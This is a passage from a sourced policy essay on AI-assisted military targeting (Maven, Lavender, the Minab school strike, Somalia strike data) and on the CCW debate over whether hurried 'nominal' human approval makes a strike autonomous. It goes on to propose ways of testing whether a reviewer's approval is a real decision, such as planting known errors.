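An officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

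He may have saved the 75 seconds because Maven shows in one window the information he used to search for in four programs, in which case he may still spend as long thinking about it. But if he saved the time by accepting the software's match between two sources instead of comparing them himself, he has given up a check. His estimate isn't detailed enough to show which happened, and it describes how fast he could work, not how fast he usually did. Other people may also have spent hours on the same targets before they reached him.

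An officer who approves 30 targets an hour without AI has only two minutes for each, so he is probably also relying on the file in front of him.

Even if Maven didn't make his judgement any worse, he would approve more wrong strikes per hour because he works faster. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and he catches 80% of those, like the careful reviewer in Case A. He then wrongly approves 2% of all the recommendations he reviews, which is 0.6 wrong strikes an hour at the slower rate and 1.6 at the faster one.

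### The war with Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. The campaign reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer. That is an average of about 340 a day. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

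Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, said AI had helped cut work that once took hours or days down to seconds. He has also said that people, not software, make the final decisions about what to strike. Both statements can be true, since a person can make the final decision after software has done nearly all the work leading up to it, but neither includes how long that person had to decide.

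Some of the speed had nothing to do with approving targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting intelligence about threats to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, The Washington Institute reports. Learning of a missile launcher sooner makes a pilot safer but doesn't speed up the review of targets.

Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons for them, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Reports conflict on what Claude, Anthropic's large language model, did inside it:

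- Newsmax describes Claude as the part that lets staff question Maven in ordinary language.
- Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar who used to be a US Navy intelligence officer, says that it helps planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities.
- The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.
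- The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the New York Times account, unless "suggested" means that Claude ranked or selected from existing targets. A ranking could still affect which places the force attacks. If officers can strike only 1,000 of 3,000 candidates on the first day, the order of the list largely determines which 1,000 they look at. But there is no good public evidence that Claude found the targets itself.

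### How much time the totals leave

Dividing the staff's working time by the number of targets gives an upper limit on the average review. The Pentagon has apparently not published how many people reviewed targets for the campaign, so this table uses invented staffing levels. It assumes that each person works 12 hours a day and does nothing else:

| Reviewers | Time per target, 1,000 targets in one day | Time per target, 13,000 targets in 38 days |
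|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 2.1 minutes |
| 20 | 14.4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 500 | 6 hours | 17.5 hours |

A single officer approving 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, would get through 1,000 in twelve and a half hours. The first day's total was therefore possible with reviews that short, but it didn't require them, since 100 reviewers could have spent more than an hour on each target.

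These figures also assume that all the review took place on the day of the strike, which is almost certainly wrong. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* says officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the attack. If 20 people had worked on the first 1,000 targets for 30 days before the war, they would have had more than seven hours for each one. Each target might then have needed only a short final check on the day of the strike.

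Other unknowns would lower the estimate of review time per target. Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, which a count of strikes leaves out. If they rejected half of the targets they saw, they had half as long for each. A target that needs an analyst, a lawyer and a commander takes up three people's time. Calculating the seconds of review per target from 1,000 strikes in 24 hours requires knowing how many people reviewed targets, how many targets they rejected and when the reviews took place.

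The later part of the campaign might be more informative, because planners can't have spent years preparing a strike on a missile launcher that moved the night before. But CSIS's estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day presumably included buildings from the old lists as well as newly found targets, and it doesn't separate them.

Better evidence comes from people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays what they told Bloomberg. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including checking whether each one fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes. Officials also said the scale and speed of the campaign left less time to finalise targets.

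According to anonymous testimony, the checks got shorter, but the testimony does not include the time spent on each target. Fifty minutes would allow five minutes per target for a list of ten and 30 seconds per target for a list of 100. Part of the work was also validation rather than vetting, and an officer could validate a target well without knowing that a naval building had become a school.

### The school at Minab

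Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. The number of dead is still uncertain. Bloomberg counted 123 children. The prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 students, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a total of at least 168 adults and children.

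The Pentagon's findings have reached the public only through leaks. Investigators submitted them to CENTCOM in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, Egypt Independent reports. In October, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, though the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel the Pentagon to hand over the report.

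What officials have told journalists so far leaves large gaps:

| Possible failure | What officials have described | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The targeting database listed a naval facility, and a 2019 note about changes sat in a separate system | How many other old records were wrong |
| Software | Some staff expected Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence, but nothing suggests that it malfunctioned | Whether Maven put the school forward as a target |
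| Review | Commanders set aside alerts to re-verify old records, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Who approved the target, when, and how long they took |

The data failure is the best documented of the three because outsiders could check it. The school had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. According to Air Force Times, a Reuters investigation found that the school also had its own website.

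The record was correct when it was made, but nobody updated it, partly, it seems, because other targets had priority. The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, the New York Times reported. Before the war, analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later, according to a CNN report cited by Aydogan. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.

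The software's role is much less clear. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reports. Leaks since then have not revealed the answer. American records already listed the building as a military site, so it could have reached the strike list without any AI.

Semafor's sources blame humans rather than AI. That fits the evidence, which shows no sign of a malfunction, but it doesn't fully account for the staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, Zee News reports. The staff appear to have relied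 on a check that Maven did not yet perform. Whoever trained them or wrote the procedure should have told them what the software did not check.

Human review also failed at Minab, and the short time before the war doesn't fully explain why. Staff reviewed the building in the years after 2019, without the pressure of an air campaign, and still left the database uncorrected. More time in February 2026 would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to look outside the file. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

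Haste mattered more directly when commanders set aside the alerts about old records. Checking a recent picture of one site would probably not have taken long, but doing so for every outdated record on the list could have delayed the opening attack, and the commanders evidently decided against it. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had also shrunk from ten members to one, according to the CNN report.

The strike resulted mostly from bad data that review should have caught. If the officials are right, reliance on Maven made the failure worse, but old records and several approvals based on the same file are enough to produce such a strike. The CIA's 1999 nomination of the Chinese embassy as a target went wrong in much the same way, without AI.

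Legal responsibility doesn't depend on determining the role of each of those causes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, Zee News reports. The White House dismissed the UN council behind the mission. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration still had not directly accepted blame, though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

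The approvals had no effect on the outcome for this one target, but that is not enough to call American approval nominal in general. Even the careful reviewer in Case A lets 20 wrong strikes through, and a list of more than 1,000 targets could contain one terrible mistake even after a good review. Investigators would have to find out how many wrong targets reviewers removed before the first day and how many others they missed.

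### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

If AI-assisted targeting led to worse decisions, the effect might show up across many strikes even when the file on each one stays secret. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, looked for this effect in Somalia. It published *Maven's dawn* in November 2026 with the news site The Intercept, which ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

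Maven reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The study compares the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
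| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

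Maven might have contributed to the rise in both strikes and deaths per strike, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. But American rules changed too. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes very likely would have increased both strikes and deaths per strike even without AI.

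The rule change came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the looser rules. Researchers could partly separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change by comparing those nine months with the nine months after Maven arrived, when the formal rules were more alike. The samples would be small, though, and the looser rules may have taken time to affect what commanders did.

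The death counts are also disputed. When The Intercept (2020) compared US Africa Command's figures with Airwars data, the command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. Airwars relies on reports of strikes and harm, so changes in reporting could affect its totals, but the military's figure of two seems implausibly low.

The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may have had no help from Maven. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that drawing significant conclusions about the role of AI is "nigh impossible". He claims more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the Somali figures do not provide any. In reply to Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians.

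Early versions of the software may have been inaccurate. Manson writes that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because contractors first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Even if the error rate in Somalia were known, judging whether people caught the mistakes would require records of their reviews.

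Manson's book links Maven to one particular strike, during the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

A survivor called Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, according to Shabibi.

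If Manson's account is right, Maven clearly mattered here, because the commander might never have known about the vehicle without it. It is less clear that he deferred to Maven, because the public account doesn't include what was on his screen. Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If it reported no more than that, somebody else decided that the people inside were a threat, and the worst mistake of the night was a human one. If it also labelled them as enemies, the commander may have accepted a wrong recommendation during a raid that left him little time to check it.

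## Which proposed definitions treat a nominal human as no human?

Whether a strike with nominal human approval is autonomous depends on how the word is defined, so even complete records of the strikes in Gaza, Iran and Somalia could not settle the question. Human Rights Watch disregarded some token human roles in its 2012 definition. In 2024 the chair of a United Nations expert group proposed going further and treating weapons that need only "nominal human input" as autonomous, but later drafts did not include the proposal.

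### Human Rights Watch's definition

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch called a weapon fully autonomous if it needed no human input, or if a person supervised it too loosely to matter. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets might give its operator half a second to cancel each shot. He would have the power to cancel any of them but would hardly ever manage it in time, so the gun would probably count as fully autonomous under this definition.

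An officer who approves names from Lavender, the program that scored people in Gaza, differs from a supervisor with a veto because no strike goes ahead if he does nothing. Human Rights Watch put weapons that fire only on a human command in a separate category, with no exception for thoughtless commands. Its reasoning could still extend to him. If a veto doesn't count when nobody has time to use it, an approval that nobody has time to consider seems just as empty.

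### "Only nominal human input"

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. In 2023 states asked the group to draft elements of a possible instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft dated 26 July 2024, known as the rolling text.

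The draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system much as the American directive does. Its next sentence extended the description to weapon systems that need "only nominal human input after activation" and so operate "without context-appropriate human involvement and judgement".

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, supported the extra sentence. Its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) argued that the wording would help prevent loopholes and bad-faith readings. Without it, a manufacturer could take a drone that hunts tanks by itself, add a button for the operator to press before each shot, and claim that the drone was no longer autonomous. Article 36 also wanted states to forbid any use of force without meaningful human control, whether or not the weapon counted as autonomous.

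Campaigners had real cases in mind. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) cited evidence of "nominal" or "performative" human control and its devastating effects in a statement to the group's first session of 2024. At the August session, Stop Killer Robots (2024), an international campaign for a treaty, said it was horrified by reports of Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza.

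The sentence might not have covered those systems. It applied only to weapon systems, and the draft also excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons. Lavender produces a list of people. If an officer approves a name and a separate crewed aircraft drops the bomb, a state could argue that the software is not a weapon and the aircraft is not autonomous. The wording fits much better for an armed drone that proposes targets from its own camera and waits for a person to click.

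The words "after activation" cause a similar difficulty. The drone's operator clicks after switching the weapon on, but in the warehouse example the officer approves the strike before anyone arms the bomb. His input comes after activation only if activation means switching on the recommendation software.

It is also unclear whether the sentence was about the machine or the person using it. A program with an approve button requires one click, whether the operator studies the footage for an hour or for a second. Read literally, the sentence would cover almost any weapon with such a button, even if the operator is careful. But the phrase about involvement and judgement suggests that the operator's conduct matters, in which case the same drone could be autonomous with one operator and not with another. The draft did not settle this or explain how small an input had to be to count as nominal.

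The same draft prohibited lethal autonomous weapon systems that "operate without appropriate control or human judgement". A weapon covered by the sentence on nominal input would almost automatically have fallen under this prohibition too. Campaigners presumably welcomed that, but a state that already had weapons with approve buttons could have seen it as a strong reason to oppose the sentence.

### August 2024

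The group spent nearly three days of its five-day August session on how to characterise these weapons. The United Nations' *Chair’s summary* (2024) sets out the arguments about nominal input without naming the states that made them. Some delegations noted that people could interpret the term in different ways and that it might fit better elsewhere in the text, perhaps among the prohibitions and regulations. Others wanted to keep it where it was, because otherwise a minimal human action after activation could exempt a weapon from the rules.

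The idea would have been weaker outside the definition, because a rule about lethal autonomous weapon systems applies only to weapons that meet the definition. If a human's single click is enough to exclude a weapon, a later rule against nominal control never applies to it.

The complaint about vagueness is more persuasive, though it also applies to other terms. When the group later discussed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", Russia called the phrase subjective and the United States said that states interpreted such terms differently (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). The phrase nevertheless stayed in the draft.

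In den Bosch issued new versions of the characterisation on 27, 28 and 30 August. The 27 August version apparently still contained the reference to nominal input, since several delegations later asked to return to it for that reason. The last version left the reference out. Stop Killer Robots reports that this version came out of private consultations with a small group of states.

According to Varella's *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024), Panama objected that most of those present had supported the deleted words. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a treaty, but in den Bosch's own summary confirms that not everyone agreed to the deletion. Neither account names the states that asked for it.

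### Does one click count as intervention?

The wording on the human's part changed several times after that:

| Draft | When a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | It acts without further intervention by a human operator after activation, or with "only nominal human input" |
| 26 November 2024 | It acts without intervention by a human "user" in carrying out the tasks |
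| 18 December 2025 | It acts without intervention by a human "operator" in carrying out the tasks |
| Discussed on 31 August 2026 | It acts without intervention by a human operating it, unless personnel determine the specific target |

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology. Such a system can identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator".

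Acheson (2026) notes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the word "functionally" was new. The November 2024 draft had only "an integrated combination". Article 36 had warned in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* that this wording could imply that all the parts must sit in one physical unit. With the added word, a state could more easily argue that a targeting program on a server and a drone hundreds of kilometres away form a single weapon system. The 2025 draft might therefore cover some recommendation software that the July 2024 draft left out.

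Requiring human approval would probably take the same software back outside the definition. If the drone cannot attack until an officer clicks "approve", that click is an intervention in the ordinary sense of the word, and the draft does not require an intervention to be careful or informed. The draft also lists the three tasks together, so a system falls outside the definition if a person has to step in to complete any of them.

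An officer who clicks on everything still intervenes in engaging the target, which is also on the list, because the click releases the attack. This holds even if the officer does not intervene in the selection because the software has already made it. The drafting history also suggests that such clicks count as intervention, since the group removed a sentence that would have disregarded them. That history is not conclusive, because some delegations only wanted to move the idea elsewhere.

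The draft closes part of the loophole because its test is what a system "can" do. A drone with an automatic mode can attack without intervention, even if its operators always choose the mode that needs a click. A button would not exempt the drone if the software can bypass it, but probably would if the drone cannot fire without it. Inspectors could check this from the design alone, but the test does not address an officer who presses an indispensable button without looking.

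The December draft also recommends that states prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The July 2024 draft had a similar line, so this one did not replace the deleted sentence. Article 36 linked automation bias to the risk of "nominal human decision-making" in its comments on the November 2024 draft.

But the recommendation applies only to lethal autonomous weapon systems. If a click takes a system out of that category, the recommendation doesn't apply to officers who review lists of targets, even though automation bias is most likely to matter in their work. It could still help a commander who fails to switch off an autonomous weapon because they trust it too much.

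The argument over token human roles continued as a debate about control. At an online meeting in May 2025, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that the law of war does not always require direct human control while a weapon selects and engages targets. Human Rights Watch replied that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, as Varella reports. The Interagency Institute said that control can be meaningful only if the tempo of operations stays within human cognitive limits. Both remarks resemble the critics' case against hurried approvals, but they concerned how much control an autonomous weapon needs, not whether a human-approved weapon should count as autonomous.

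### The exclusion added in 2026

By mid-2026 the draft explicitly stated that some human decisions take a weapon out of the category. The wording comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript of the debate on 31 August. Under paragraph 25, a weapon still counts if a human only "determines a set of potential targets" or their characteristics, but not if "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or specific group of targets.

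India's delegate supported this as a distinction between nominal input and input that would effectively remove autonomy. The term "nominal input" therefore remained in use in the debate, but India seems to have meant that the person's instruction is too general, whereas the 2024 draft meant that the person exercised too little judgement.

The two meanings give different answers for Lavender. An order to attack everyone rated above 80 describes a kind of target, so under the 2026 wording it would not stop a weapon from counting as autonomous. An officer's approval of one named man concerns a specific target, so it probably would, even if the officer gave it in a second. Under the 2024 meaning, that one-second approval should not count.

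Critics could still argue that an officer who approves whatever appears on his screen does not "determine" the target. Israel's delegate gave that argument some support by saying there was consensus that a system falls outside the definition "when a human exercises judgment and selects the target". An officer who told Abraham that he contributed only a stamp of approval would hardly fit that description. But Israel was asking for a clearer account of "potential targets", not proposing to examine how well officers think, and the draft did not mention judgement at this point.

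France said that if a human does the targeting instead of the system, the paragraph does not apply, but international humanitarian law still does. This fairly answers the fear that excluded strikes would escape the law. An officer who approves a strike on a school without checking may break the existing rules on precautions, however the software is classified. The exclusion would exempt the officer's force only from the additional measures for autonomous weapons, such as limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate.

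Nobody in that morning's debate asked to restore the sentence on nominal input. Cuba's delegate came closest, saying that choosing a specific target during planning does not guarantee meaningful human control during the attack. The delegate wanted such control to be an extra condition for any exclusion.

Brazil proposed a more concrete condition, that personnel must also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Brazil was worried about weapons that can circle for hours or days in search of a chosen target while the situation on the ground changes. The condition might also have affected the approval of targets from a list. An officer who approved a man's name, but not when or where to strike him, would not have met the condition alone. Switzerland supported the idea, and Norway and Peru showed interest.

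Other states wanted a narrower category or no further change. Türkiye would discuss the wording only if the exclusion remained "in full". China wanted to delete the sentence on potential targets because it might cover missiles that people direct. Norway called the 2026 text "a marked step back" from the previous version but was willing to accept it as a compromise.

Much of the debate concerned the phrase "specific group of targets". Pakistan and the ICRC feared that it could include a whole class, such as tanks in general, so that a weapon that selects which tanks to attack would escape the rules. On the last day, 4 September, in den Bosch replied that the phrase meant a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they had identified, according to the United Nations transcript. A system that picks its own targets within a category would still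 be covered by the rules.

The remark containing the word "themselves" is about tank formations, and nothing suggests that in den Bosch was thinking of machine-made lists. An opponent of nominal approval could use the word to argue that an officer has not determined a group if software assembled it, but that would stretch the remark a long way.

He also said that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what it was designed for. The exclusion depends on what personnel do in a particular attack, so a drone with automatic and manual modes could be a lethal autonomous weapon system in one attack and not in the next. States had therefore already accepted that classification could depend on whether someone chose a specific target, but they had not agreed to make it depend on how carefully the person chose.

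The group adopted its final report by consensus (United Nations, 2026). By then, organisations that wanted strong rules had largely accepted paragraph 25. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the characterisation "workable and principled" and said states must not weaken it. Stop Killer Robots also called it workable, although the campaign had praised the reference to nominal input two years earlier. Both were trying to prevent further narrowing and wanted states to move on to a binding treaty, so their support is weak evidence that they thought a token approval should count as human control.

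### Dividing up the work

Sari (2026), in a University of Exeter working paper, argues that the definition should depend mainly on how the operator and the system divide the work, rather than on whether a human intervened. Sari splits the legal duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object.

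The four elements describe the warehouse case more fully than the phrase "in the loop" does. The software found the building, scored the evidence, labelled the place a weapons store and supplied the address. An officer who approves without looking has added nothing to any of the four elements, whereas one who opens the footage and sees sacks of flour has reassessed the reliability of the evidence and changed the outcome. A lawyer may have considered the target's legal status, but only on the assumption that the label was true.

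Sari also argues that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify when activating an autonomous weapon, because the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon later selects. This supports keeping people responsible for the choice of target, but it does not show that a strike becomes autonomous when they neglect that responsibility. An officer who fails to verify a target can still be the one who decided to attack it, just as a doctor who signs a prescription without reading it has still prescribed the drug.

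CSIS and Villar each address only part of the problem. CSIS suggests treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would include the software, but an officer's approval could still keep the chain from being classed as autonomous. Villar criticises the approval but does not reclassify the software.

A definition would classify a strike from Lavender's list as autonomous only if it treated the software and the separate aircraft as one system and disregarded an approval given without judgement. None of the drafts clearly did both. The July 2024 draft could disregard such an approval but probably did not cover the software. The December 2025 draft might cover the software, but the approval would probably still count under it.

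### Two more years of talks

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. A group of experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, but A News reports that states did not agree to negotiate a legally binding treaty. The ICRC regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states had backed treaty negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

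States can still reopen the question of nominal approval, because paragraph 25 is only a working characterisation and one of its clauses allows states to modify it and to include or exclude types of system later. Pakistan cited that clause as a reason not to insist on perfect wording before negotiations begin. Norway warned that it is easier to narrow a definition later than to widen it. If Norway is right, supporters of the 2024 sentence are now in a weaker position. If the new group also works by consensus, a single state could block the sentence from being restored.

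A separate rule on software that recommends targets would avoid the argument over whether such software is autonomous. But the new mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems, so a state could object that strikes approved by a human fall outside it.

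## How could a real decision be told from a nominal one?

The states negotiating in Geneva never settled how small a person's contribution has to be before it counts as nominal. An actual-role test, which classifies a system or strike by what the human did or could do rather than by the role on paper, requires that threshold. Some possible criteria concern the reviewer's opportunity to decide: enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, and the authority and competence to refuse. Others concern results: how often the reviewer refuses, how many planted errors he catches, and whether the outcome would have differed without him.

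### Enough time

Software logs and staffing records can show how long a reviewer had for each target. To judge whether that was enough, an investigator must also know how long a proper check takes, which will differ between a parked tank and a flat in a crowded street.

The time spent on a decision is an unreliable test of whether it was real. An officer who studies a warehouse for half an hour and approves the strike, even though sacks of flour are in plain view, would pass the test, while an analyst who rejects the same target in five seconds because she watched the building all the previous week would fail it.

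The time allowed should be long enough to check the software's answer. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes this point about nuclear early warning. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more of that time to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so officers would have to verify the warning, which could use up the time saved.

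Amoroso and colleagues call this shortage of time inherent, because nobody can slow the missile down. They contrast it with the shortage commanders create by pressing staff to keep up with the software, and take their example from the Israeli officers' disputed accounts of Gaza. Commanders can end this second kind of shortage by asking for fewer targets.

### Evidence from outside the machine

Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. Even with all day to decide and full authority to refuse, this person would have no grounds for refusing.

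To apply this criterion, investigators need to know what evidence the reviewer could open, what he did open and where each item came from. Evidence from people can still repeat the machine's mistake or another person's. In 1999, American reviewers checked the Chinese embassy's coordinates against a database that already contained the same error.

The criterion misses an officer who could open good drone footage with one click but never does. A stricter version would require him to open it, though a log can't show whether he looked at the screen.

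### Authority and competence to refuse

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories. Advisers had the formal right to override it, but heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from doing so. The example comes from *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons of work by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

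The rulebook is therefore poor evidence of authority. Investigators would learn more from what happened to people who refused in the past. Amoroso and colleagues describe one reason an officer might go along with the software. He will take the blame if he overrides it and is wrong, but he can blame the AI if he approves a bad recommendation.

Competence is easier to test. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests periodically testing operators without the software. An analyst who can't recognise a weapons store in drone footage unaided is unlikely to notice when the software misidentifies one.

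A highly trained general with full authority to refuse can still sign a target list without reading it. If each of the three invented reviewers has ten minutes per target, drone footage and a written right to refuse, the careless reviewer in Case B meets the criteria for time, evidence and authority as well as the careful ones in Cases A and C.

These criteria work better for exposing a nominal approval than for proving a real one. If a reviewer can see only the label "weapons store", he can't check whether it is correct, so investigators can tell that his approval was nominal without measuring his attention.

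### How often the reviewer refuses

Anyone with access to the logs can count refusals, and the EDPS checklist lists the frequency of overrides as something to measure. It also warns that software that needs frequent human correction is poorly designed and should not be used.

A minimum refusal rate would be a poor test of care. If a force required every reviewer to refuse at least 1.5% of recommendations, the careless reviewer in Case B would pass with 1.9% and the careful one in Case C would fail with 1.3%.

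Frequent agreement with a program's ratings doesn't prove automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) discusses a program that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decisions about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the ratings. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but it gives no figures on how often officers followed wrong ratings.

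### Planted errors

A catch rate is hard to measure in live work, because nobody knows how many of the approved recommendations were wrong. Testers can instead add recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects. The EDPS checklist recommends doing this regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided the tests don't affect anyone outside or make the operators' work worse. It cites no experiments on how well the practice works.

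Laboratory studies in which the correct answers are known can at least show when experts fail. The 2025 EDPS report describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists judged 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

Suppose testers slip 50 errors into each invented reviewer's list, and the reviewer catches them at the same rate as real ones:

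| | Case A: careful reviewer | Case B: careless reviewer | Case C: careful reviewer, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recommendations refused | 12.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | about 40 | about 5 | about 40 |
| Catch rate estimated from the test (95% confidence interval) | 67% to 89% | 4% to 21% | 67% to 89% |
| Upper limit on wrong strikes per 1,000 recommendations | about 31 | about 171 | about 3 |
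| Actual wrong strikes per 1,000 recommendations | 20 | 90 | 2 |

The planted errors clearly separate the careless reviewer from the careful ones. Fifty are enough for that, although the estimates remain rough.

The upper limits show that refusals become informative once testers know the catch rate. The reviewer in Case C refused about 13 real recommendations, so he can't have caught more than 13 real errors. If he catches 80% of errors, there were at most about 16 in the list, and he missed about three of them at most. In general:

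**wrong strikes ≤ refusals × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate**

The catch rate alone is not enough, because an officer who refuses everything would catch all 50 planted errors. Testers also have to include recommendations they have verified as right and count how many of those the officer being tested refuses. With both figures they can calculate Youden's index, which would be zero for an officer who refuses everything.

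The hardest part of testing a reviewer is planting errors that resemble the real ones. Suppose half the real errors are visible in drone footage, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. The other half come from outdated databases, and he catches none. His true catch rate is 40%, but testers who plant only errors visible in the footage will measure 80%. Such a test would probably have missed the weakness that led to the strike on the school in Minab, where the official record was years out of date.

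Planted errors also measure how someone reviews over weeks or months, so they can't show whether the reviewer paid attention to one target. They are better suited to classifying a system, or a unit that uses it, than a single strike. Even then, someone has to choose the catch rate that separates real decisions from nominal ones. Rates of 80% and 10% are easy to classify, but 40% is not.

### Whether the outcome would have differed

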